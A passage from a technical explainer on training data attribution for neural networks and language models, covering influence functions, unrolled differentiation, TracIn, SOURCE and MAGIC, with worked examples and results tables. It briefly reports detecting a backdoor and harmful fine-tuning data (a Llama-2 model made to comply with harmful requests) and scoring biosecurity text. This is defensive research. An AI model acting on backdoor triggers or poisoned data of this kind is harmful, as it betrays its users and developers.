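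However, the models without these documents still scored 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. Accuracy fell to the baseline only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the data. Joint occurrences help models learn facts, but those in the latest stretch of data are not the only source of the models' accuracy. The remaining accuracy may come from documents in earlier batches, or from chains of documents that link the subject to the answer. The experiment used a different type of model and changed only 150 or 500 training steps, so it supports the direction of the effect that Elazar and colleagues found but cannot confirm its size.

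## Influence functions: estimating the effect from the final model

The slope f′(1) is the rate at which a behaviour responds to one document's data weight. A causal graph cannot supply this slope, but if training has reached a minimum of the loss, an analyst can calculate it from the final model and the training data using a formula called the influence function. Statisticians developed the formula in the 1970s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017.

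### The derivation

Suppose that training with data weights w minimises the objective

J(θ, w) = (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ), summed over the n training examples,

where θ stands for the parameters and ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example i. Let θ*(w) be the parameters at the minimum and m(θ) the measured behaviour, so that f(w) = m(θ*(w)).

1. At a minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero: (1/n) Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ*(w)) = 0.
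2. This stays true as the weight of example k changes, so the left side has a derivative of zero with respect to w_k. The weight enters both directly and through θ*, which gives H · dθ*/dw_k + (1/n) ∇ℓ_k(θ*) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, with one row and one column per parameter. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.
3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ*/dw_k = −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ*), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian.
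4. By the chain rule, the behaviour changes at the rate ∂f/∂w_k = −(1/n) ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ*), where ∇m is the gradient of the behaviour and ᵀ marks a dot product.

Removal lowers w_k from 1 to 0, so its predicted effect is minus this rate:

f(w) − f(1) ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(θ*).

Removing an example moves the parameters in a direction that raises the loss on that example. They move furthest in directions where the objective is nearly flat, because moving that way barely increases it, and H⁻¹ accounts for this. For a group of examples, the predicted effect is the sum of the individual predictions.

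The first step of the derivation is valid only if training has reached a minimum. The objective must also curve upward in every direction, or H may have no inverse, and the change in weight must be small enough for a straight line to describe the response. If the objective is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, every run that reaches the bottom ends with the same parameters, whatever its seed and data order, so the final model and the data are enough to determine the effect of removal. They were not enough in the earlier example of two runs that both stopped at θ = 2, because neither run had reached its minimum.

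### A worked example

For example, a model with one parameter, θ, fits the numbers 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0, with loss ½(θ − x_i)² on each number x_i. The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 6, and its Hessian is 1. At that minimum, the loss gradient for a 10 is 6 − 10 = −4. If the measured behaviour is θ, the predicted effect of removing one 10 is (1/5) × (−4) = −0.8.

| Removed | Predicted change | Predicted mean | Actual change | Actual mean |
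|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 | −0.8 | 5.2 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Two 10s | −1.6 | 4.4 | −2.67 | 3.33 |

The formula underestimates both effects because it doesn't account for there being fewer numbers left to average. Removing k of the 10s changes the mean by −4k/(5 − k), while the formula gives −4k/5. With 5,000 numbers in the same proportions, the prediction for one removal would be almost exact. But large removals would still be a problem. For removing two fifths of the data, the formula would still predict a change of −1.6, when the actual change is −2.67. Even the exact effects of single removals, −1.0 each, add up to only −2.0, not the −2.67 from removing two of the five numbers together.

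If the model misbehaves whenever θ is above 4, removing one 10 leaves it misbehaving, and removing two stops it. The formula predicts a mean of 4.4 after two removals, which wrongly implies that the misbehaviour continues. Using the yes-or-no outcome as m would be worse, because its slope at 6 is zero and every example would get a score of zero. Analysts therefore use a smooth behaviour surrogate, but they then need to know how far it must move before the behaviour changes.

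### The proximal Bregman response

Neural networks violate the assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, the loss has many minima, and its curvature can be zero or negative in some directions. Analysts therefore add a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, a change called damping. They also replace the Hessian H in the formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature.

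Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between the altered formula and real retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because the formula describes a change that starts from the finished model, while retraining starts from the original parameters. A finished model that has memorised a telephone number may keep it during further training on other data, whereas a model that never saw the number would not know it.
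- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished model would change with more training even if nobody removed any data.
- Linearisation error comes from extrapolating along a straight line.
- Solver error comes from calculating the inverse only approximately.

The first three gaps made up most of the difference in tests on networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language. Bae and colleagues concluded that the altered formula is a fairly accurate estimate of something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response. It is the θ that minimises

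(1/n) Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) − ε ℓ_k(θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θ_s|²,

where θ_s stands for the finished model's parameters and ε = 1/n corresponds to removal. The term D_i is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs on example i have moved from the finished model's outputs. With the squared-error loss used above, it is half the squared difference. The whole expression describes a model that gets worse on example k while keeping its parameters and all its training predictions close to what they were.

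To test this, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from a tenth of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
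| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations computed from only twenty deletions are imprecise, and the rank correlation for LeNet in the last column was only 0.52, but the difference between the columns is large. Linearisation error also rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more of the data, as in the example of the mean.

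They argue that the response can replace retraining for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. That is reasonable when someone will inspect the highest-scoring examples by hand. Estimating f(w) − f(1) is harder, because retraining without the data can change the model's other predictions, and the response penalises those changes. This distinction matters when reading newer evaluations. For example, *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the response to groups of examples and evaluates its estimates against that response instead of against retrained models.

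### Many runs and many minima

A second defence, which concerns the randomness of training, relies on unrolled differentiation. This method uses a full record of training to calculate how the final parameters respond to w_k, following the derivative through every step. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this derivative approaches the influence-function formula as training continues, even if the loss is not bowl-shaped.

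The example of the mean shows why. Let r be the derivative of θ with respect to the weight of one data point with value 10. If a run starts at θ = 6 with a learning rate of ½, each step halves r and adds 0.4, so r goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and approaches 0.8. In general, r stops changing when H · r = −(1/n) ∇ℓ_k, which is the equation in step 2 of the derivation.

The proof requires the learning rate to shrink suitably and the run to settle quickly enough into a local minimum. The example's gradient must also have no component in directions where the loss is completely flat, because r can depend on the run's history along those directions and the formula omits that part. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the omitted part had little effect on the predictions.

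Different seeds lead to different minima, each with its own influence estimate. Training several models and shifting each by its own estimate gives an approximate sample of the models that retraining without the example would produce. The formula can therefore help estimate the average effect of removing the example, or the change in how much the runs vary. In one test on handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used it to choose examples whose removal would make a measurement vary less between runs, and retraining without them reduced the variation as predicted.

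This account also offers a reply to critics who found that influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". As with the LDS, noise between runs lowers the correlation, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect of one removal would match the results of a few runs poorly. Noise may explain part of the low correlations in the table above. But the theorem applies to runs that converge to a minimum, and training of large language models usually stops well before that. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) accepts that influence functions may work poorly in this situation, and notes that unrolled differentiation does not require convergence.

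### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters, in which parameters with a lower total training loss are more likely. The derivative of the average behaviour with respect to w_k is then

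−Cov(ℓ_k(θ), m(θ)),

where Cov is the covariance over this distribution. If parameters that do badly on example k also tend to produce less of the behaviour, then giving the example more weight increases the behaviour.

For the five numbers, with no prior preference for any θ, the distribution is a bell curve with mean 6 and variance 1/5. The covariance between the loss on a 10 and θ is −4 × 1/5 = −0.8. The derivative is the negative of this covariance, 0.8, so the predicted effect of removal is −0.8, as before. In a network, the distribution also reflects some of the shape of the loss beyond its curvature at one point.

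Sampling from the full distribution is impractical for a large network, so Kreer and colleagues keep the samples near the trained model. They take small training steps, adding random noise and a pull towards the original parameters, and record the losses along the way. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the resulting scores predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as EK-FAC, the leading approximation of the inverse Hessian, and better than TRAK. EK-FAC was about five times faster on these small networks.

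On the largest Pythia models that Kreer and colleagues tried, the covariance method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries. They did not retrain those models to check the scores, and in a retraining test on a much smaller Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, the method did worse than EK-FAC. The distribution also depends on the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, so analysts who choose different settings are estimating different quantities. Kreer and colleagues say that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose these settings.

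### How EK-FAC made the calculation possible for language models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used iterative methods such as LiSSA, which approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient without writing H down. These can need thousands of steps. Language models became practical subjects through a series of approximations that researchers had first devised to speed up training. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, separate them as follows:

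1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix.
2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix to invert.
3. Within a layer, treat the input activations and the gradients at its output as statistically independent. The layer's matrix then becomes a Kronecker product A ⊗ S, in which A describes how the inputs vary together and S does the same for the output gradients. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.
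4. Keep the directions that A and S supply, but measure the curvature along each of them again from the data.

The third step gives K-FAC, and the fourth turns it into EK-FAC. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and S have about 17 million each.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They stated that, for models that have not converged, their scores approximate the proximal Bregman response. Their work therefore extended influence functions to larger models, but the scores still did not estimate what retraining such a model would do.

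Hong and colleagues tested whether the approximations matter, using small networks and 1,797 images of digits. More accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's errors in the amount of curvature, which the fourth step corrects. *Under the Influence* was a later study of GPT-2 models in which the same correction made no clear difference, so the small-network result may not carry over to language models.

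### Negative results on fine-tuned models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concluded that influence functions do not work in most settings. The team fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, by training a small set of added weights. In one task, the training data mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. The team took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and checked how often each method ranked a harmful training example first. The table gives the results for Llama-2.

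| Method | Half of the data harmful | A quarter harmful | About 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, no Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf (a fast approximate inverse) | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Representation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

Because 8% of the data was harmful, choosing at random would succeed about 8% of the time, so none of the gradient methods beat chance on Llama-2. On Mistral they reached 10% to 21%, compared with 96% for representation similarity. The harmful examples as a group did cause the behaviour, since Llama-2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture and with less than 1% after training on the harmless examples alone.

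The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that the damping term λ outweighs the Hessian. A direction with curvature h is scaled by 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ when h is much smaller than λ, and the formula then reduces to comparing gradients. LiSSA and plain gradient similarity score nearly the same, which supports this explanation. The second is that fine-tuning reaches no clear point of convergence, and the gradient methods' accuracy was unstable from one checkpoint to the next.

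The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that parameter changes do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13 on their measure, but had very different results. This argument is weaker than the other two because the influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour. The result depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, so two changes of equal size can have opposite effects.

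Defenders can also point out that the study did not include EK-FAC and that its tests favor methods that measure similarity. Harmful requests have similar representations inside a model, so representation similarity detects them well, but it did much worse than TracIn with the answer's logit on the science-question backdoor described earlier. A correct leave-one-out score for a redundant harmful example could also be close to zero, as with the ten copies of one fact. These replies explain the failure, but a developer looking for the harmful data would still have been misled.

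### Controlled tests in pre-training

In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues tried to establish what caused a model's correct answers before scoring any data. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, once on the full text and once without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. They then scored training sentences only for test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, filtering lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

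They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version of a test sentence minus their influence on the incorrect version. With the largest grammar model, the share of the top ten that contained the relevant construction was at most 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for words like "anymore" and for certain questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 reached 100%. For facts, the best method reached 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity without a Hessian was consistently the weakest.

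Sentences without the construction may still have helped the model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For the facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% named both. Those naming only one may also have contributed, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, so their results don't show whether sentences like these were indirect evidence or errors. They also used only one seed per model. They scaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." and discards information about the size of each effect.

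On a benchmark of real-world facts, Yu and colleagues removed each method's highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured the fall in factual accuracy, averaged over eight seeds. At the largest removal, accuracy fell by 30% with standard EK-FAC, 8% with TRAK, and 7% with a plain dot product of gradients. When they dropped the factor 1 − p from the gradients, as in their tests on invented facts, the fall grew to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC and the dot product, they also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document, and the falls grew to 46% and 23%.

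The theory does not account for this improvement, because its derivation uses the gradient of the loss that training minimised, while the corrected score uses a different gradient. A likely reason for the improvement is that the final model's gradients show only how much a document would still change the model. That can be very little even if the document changed the model a great deal when training first reached it.

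## Following a weight change through the logged run

Unrolled differentiation estimates how much a document changed the model when training first reached it. An analyst goes back to that step, works out how a slightly different weight on the document would have altered it, and carries the difference through every later step. Unlike the inverse-Hessian formula, this method accounts for the learning rate, the optimiser and the document's place in the data order.

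### The chain of updates

For plain gradient descent, let r_t be the derivative of the parameters θ_t with respect to one data weight, w_k. It starts at zero, because the weight has not yet affected anything. Differentiating the update rule gives

r_(t+1) = (I − η_t H_t) r_t − η_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t),

where η_t is the learning rate, H_t is the Hessian of the batch's loss and I is the identity matrix. The last term appears only when example k is in batch t. It is the direct effect of the weight, since a little more weight makes that step a little longer.

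The first term carries earlier effects forward, because once the parameters have shifted, the code computes the next gradient at a different point. In directions where the loss curves upward, the factor I − η_t H_t shrinks the difference between the shifted run and the original. The difference stays the same in flat directions and grows in directions of negative curvature. At the end of the run, the derivative of the behaviour is ∇m(θ_T)ᵀ r_T, and the predicted effect of removing the example is minus that number.

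Two steps are enough to show how this works. A model with one parameter, θ, starts at θ = 0 and trains with a learning rate of 0.5. Its first training example has a target of 10, and its second has a target of 0. The loss is ½(θ − target)², so the gradient is θ − target and the curvature is 1. The measured behaviour is the final θ.

1. The first step gives θ = 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 10) = 5.
2. The second step gives θ = 5 − 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5.

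The derivative for the first example is 5 after the first step. The second step multiplies it by 1 − 0.5, which leaves +2.5. The derivative for the second example is zero until the second step, which makes it −0.5 × 5 = −2.5.

| Removed | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Second example | +2.5 | +2.5 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

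The prediction is exact for removing either example alone but wrong for removing both. The full formula for this run is f(w) = 5w₁(1 − 0.5w₂), which is linear in each weight when the other is fixed at 1. But it also contains the product w₁w₂, because the second example's only effect is to undo part of the first's. Removing the first example therefore leaves nothing to undo, and adding the two separate effects doesn't account for this.

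Unrolling also distinguishes the two earlier one-example runs that both stopped at θ = 2. The derivative is 2 in run A and 1 in run B, which are the true sizes of the removal effects.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, also follows the training path but does not propagate the weight change through later steps. Each time training uses an example, the ideal version of TracIn takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the behaviour's gradient at the current parameters, then multiplies it by the learning rate. It then adds up these products over the run. In practice, analysts compute them at a handful of checkpoints.

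In the two-step run, the behaviour is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. TracIn credits the first example with raising θ by 5 and the second with lowering it by 2.5. These credits add up to 2.5, the net change in θ, so they account correctly for the path, but they don't measure the effect of removing an example. Removing the first example lowers the result by 2.5, not 5, because the second step halves that example's contribution. In a real run, thousands of later steps may shrink, enlarge or change the direction of an early contribution.

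*MathaMAGICal* compared full unrolling over short stretches of training with gradient products at a single checkpoint. On the same retrained models, the unrolled scores reached an LDS of 0.57 to 0.99, while the gradient products stayed near zero. TracIn normally uses several checkpoints, so this comparison does not test TracIn itself. TracIn did find most of the poisoned examples in the science-question backdoor, but it can find relevant examples and still misestimate the size of the effect of removing them.

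### SOURCE

Exact unrolling needs the parameters at every step, but most logs contain only some checkpoints. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes SOURCE, a method that uses averages to approximate the missing steps. It divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate η, the average gradients and the average curvature H as constant within each. It also treats the gradients and curvature at different steps as statistically independent. The factors for all K steps of a segment then reduce to a single factor, exp(−ηKH). The experiments needed only six checkpoints.

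Suppose a segment has 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, so that ηK = 10. About 99% of an earlier change remains after the segment in a direction with curvature 0.001, compared with e^(−10), or about 0.005%, in a direction with curvature 1.

SOURCE also accounts for the effect of examples used within the segment. In a direction with curvature h, it multiplies the example's gradient by (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h. When h is 1, this factor is almost exactly 1, the same as with the inverse Hessian. When h is 0.001, SOURCE gives about 10 and the inverse Hessian gives 1,000. The inverse Hessian gives a larger value because it assumes that training continued until the parameters settled, and 100 steps is far too few for that in such a flat direction.

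An influence function with damping λ uses the multiplier 1/(h + λ). If λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1, the two multipliers are about 0.9 and 9.9, close to those of SOURCE. A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with one segment, which gives analysts a reason to set λ to 1/(ηK) instead of tuning it by hand.

Using several segments helps most with models trained in stages. SOURCE calculates a pre-training document's effect at the end of pre-training, then multiplies it by the factor for fine-tuning. An influence function cannot separate the stages, and it assumes that the final parameters minimise the loss on all the data, including pre-training data that the model has partly forgotten.

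SOURCE estimates the average effect over different batch orders from one starting point. It does not account for where in a segment an example appeared, so it cannot recover effects that depend on the exact step.

### MAGIC and the backward pass

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the derivative exactly for one run. Carrying r_t forward would require a separate calculation for every training example, so MAGIC starts from the measured behaviour and works backward. At each step it keeps Δ_t, the derivative of the final behaviour with respect to the parameters and optimiser state at that step.

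In the two-step run, Δ is 1 at the end. Raising the second example's weight moves θ at a rate of −2.5 during the second step, so the derivative for that example is −2.5 × 1 = −2.5. Going back through that step multiplies Δ by 1 − 0.5, giving 0.5. Raising the first example's weight moves θ at a rate of 5 during the first step, so its derivative is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and one would also be enough for a million examples.

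The difficulty is that the backward pass needs the states in reverse order. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that standard software for derivatives would have to store terabytes of intermediate results even for a small digit classifier. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and re-executes training to recover the others:

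1. Run the training once and save the state at the start of each of k equal segments.
2. Return to the last segment, run it again, and save the state at the start of each of k smaller segments.
3. Repeat until k consecutive states are in memory, then carry the derivative back through them.
4. Delete those states and do the same for the stretch of training just before them.

For a run of T steps, this stores about k log_k(T) states and executes the training steps 1 + log_k(T) times. With T = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about 30 stored states and four runs' worth of training steps, plus the backward calculation. The version of MAGIC in *Bergson*, an open-source library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps computation proportional to the length of the run, but the number of stored states grows with the square root of that length.

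### How well MAGIC predicts removals

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with the same seed and data order, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instructions by training a small set of added weights. There, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size without rescaling.

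Quirke and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with their own code, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They scored 50 test passages against 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

These tests measure the effect in a single run, while SOURCE estimates an average effect. Some of the gap therefore comes from this difference, but none of the tests measures how much.

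MAGIC can become less accurate as the removal grows, because it extends a straight line from the point where every weight is 1, and the true response curves away from that line. Ilyas and Engstrom found near-perfect correlations when removing 1% of the data and weaker ones when removing 20%. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tested MAGIC again with 300 retrained models for each removal size.

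| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The decline is clear for the image classifier but absent for the language model. The language model started from a pre-trained checkpoint and saw only 2,048 further examples, so its response to the weights may have stayed nearly linear. MAGIC's best results on language models all come from this kind of fine-tuning, so we can't assume it would be as accurate for pre-training.

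These removals were all random, but Quirke and colleagues also tried a targeted one, on a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pre-training data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity-related text, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%, so MAGIC clearly found tokens that mattered. However, they did not compare MAGIC with a method that needs less computation, and they report no check of whether it had predicted the size of the increase.

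### Smooth training procedures

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same over the range of the change. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the derivatives were often infinite and generally useless for improving the training setup. They call a procedure metasmooth if its derivatives change little when the data or another part of the setup changes slightly.

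The test for this takes three training runs and no derivatives. The first run uses the original setup, the second shifts it slightly in a random direction, and the third shifts it twice as far in the same direction. The score measures whether each parameter moved the same way between the second and third runs as between the first and second, with more weight on parameters that moved further. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that equal shifts in the setup tend to have similar effects.

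The ResNet-9 experiment changed the pixels of 1,000 training images rather than the data weights. Training was not smooth with standard designs. Widening the network, moving a normalisation layer before the nonlinear function, and scaling down the final outputs made it smoother but slightly lowered accuracy.

Ilyas and Engstrom found an easier remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but MAGIC then cannot score the effect of any data on those first steps.

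Both remedies suit a developer who plans the attribution before training. An investigator who receives an ordinary finished model cannot make its training smooth. The investigator could train a smoother version and compute attribution scores for it, but those scores would describe a different model.

### Long runs

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested MAGIC on pre-training from scratch, which is harder than fine-tuning. The models were trained on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, while the test problems add first and then multiply.

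On a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step of the backward pass. Over the run's 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% multiplies a number by more than 10⁵⁰, but 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the derivative as it grew kept every score finite, but the LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each LDS is based on retraining on just 12 subsets and is consistent with chance.

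Short windows worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, four 100-step windows gave an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. They were spread over training from before the model could solve the test problems until it solved most of them. On the smaller model, extending a window to 400 steps reduced the LDS to −0.08. That window also used smaller batches, so the length may not be the only cause.

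A score from a window estimates how removing some of the data in those 100 steps would change the result at the end of them. This is narrower than f(w) − f(1) because it doesn't show whether the change would last until the end of training.

The scores were also specific to one run. Across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated at −0.01 to 0.09, so estimating the average effect from MAGIC's predictions would probably take very many seeds.

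Long runs are also a problem for approximate unrolling. Deng, Hu and colleagues studied a method that avoids second derivatives by building the curvature from the gradients of individual examples (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026). The usual version assumes plain gradient descent, even when the model was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with exact retraining after removing an example from a single update. The table gives the rank correlations.

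| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network on digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

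Matching the optimiser helped in every case, so a log that omits the optimiser's settings and state lacks information that improves the estimate. The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation at each step. It grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, so the effects of early examples are the hardest to estimate.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that indicates, without retraining, which examples have the least reliable estimates. On small digit classifiers, its output correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error. If it also works on language models, an analyst could use it to decide which estimates to check by retraining.

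### Removing several things at once

The arithmetic models show a problem similar to the one in the two-step run, where the estimate for removing both examples was wrong. Worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the data overall, so their average score was close to zero. Adding up their scores would therefore predict little change from removing them all. But when *MathaMAGICal* continued training for eight passes over a dataset without any worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing an equal amount of random data. The scores came from a single window of 100 steps, so this is not a direct test of their sum, but it shows that a group's average score can be a poor guide to how much the model needs the group.

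A more accurate prediction has to include interactions. In the two-step run, let u₁ and u₂ be the amounts by which someone lowers the two weights, so that u = 1 is removal. Then

f = 2.5 × (1 − u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

The first derivatives give the terms in u₁ and u₂. The term in u₁u₂ comes from a second derivative, and including it gives the correct answer of 0 when both examples are absent. With n training examples, there are about n² of these pairwise terms, too many to store for a large dataset. Groups of three or four examples have even more terms.

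In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proposes storing random mixtures of these terms. The method picks a random number for each example, lowers that example's weight by z times the number, where z is small, and trains the model while keeping track of the powers of z. If the numbers are a and b in the two-step run, the result is 2.5 × (1 + (b − a)z − abz²), so the coefficient of z² contains the interaction. With many examples, that coefficient contains all the pairwise interactions mixed together. By repeating this with many sets of random numbers, the analyst can estimate the terms for any small group of examples. The analyst need not know the behaviour in advance, which is an advantage over MAGIC.

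Computation and storage grow with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 times the computation of ordinary training and the storage of about 100 models. For an error of 0.01, both figures rise to about 10,000. The guarantee depends on an assumption Gunn calls stability, that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Gunn found that it held in a few experiments with a minimal language model called microgpt. It would presumably fail for a run like the one in *MathaMAGICal*, where even the first derivative overflowed.

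### Does this count as "without retraining"?

MAGIC never trains on changed data, but it does repeat parts of the original training run. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for robots that learn by imitation, describes how REPLAY rebuilds each missing model by re-executing the updates since the last saved checkpoint. Ilyas and Engstrom put the total cost for each measured behaviour at three to five times the cost of training the model. If the same ratio held for Olmo 3, whose training run cost about $2.75 million, scoring its data for one behaviour would cost $8 million to $14 million.

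MAGIC is worth this much compute only when a developer has many questions about the same behaviour. To learn the effect of removing one document, a developer with a replayable log can retrain once without it, which takes less compute than MAGIC and gives the exact answer. After about five such questions, MAGIC takes less compute than retraining for each one, and with that same compute it can rank every document in the dataset. The developer can then use exact retraining to check the few removals that matter most.

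"One behaviour" can be fairly broad. The backward pass starts from a single number, which may be the average loss on a thousand sample answers, and Quirke and colleagues treated a whole biosecurity test as one measurement. Scoring 500 answers separately would take 500 backward passes. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this number by measuring well-chosen mixtures of answers and reconstructing the individual scores. With 50 backward passes for 500 answers, their method, SPELL, reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the short stories for removals of 1%. With 100 passes it reached 0.45 and 0.55, still far less accurate than MAGIC, which scored 0.91 and 0.995.

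REPLAY also needs a log detailed enough to re-execute the run exactly, like the one Abdullah X kept, and few existing runs have one. Quirke and colleagues' tool avoids this problem by doing the training itself and saving the states it will need. They note that outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on models such as Llama and Qwen only for fine-tuning they do themselves, because the developers released only the final checkpoint.

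## Estimating effects from checkpoints and from collections of runs

Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints, which outsiders can measure without rerunning any training. Gradient methods that rely on these checkpoints have to approximate the training steps between them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared such approximations with exact step-by-step calculations and found much closer agreement late in training, when the parameters move less between checkpoints. Causal statistics can use checkpoints without any gradients, by comparing measurements of texts that were and were not included in training, or of whole runs trained on different data.

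### Difference-in-differences

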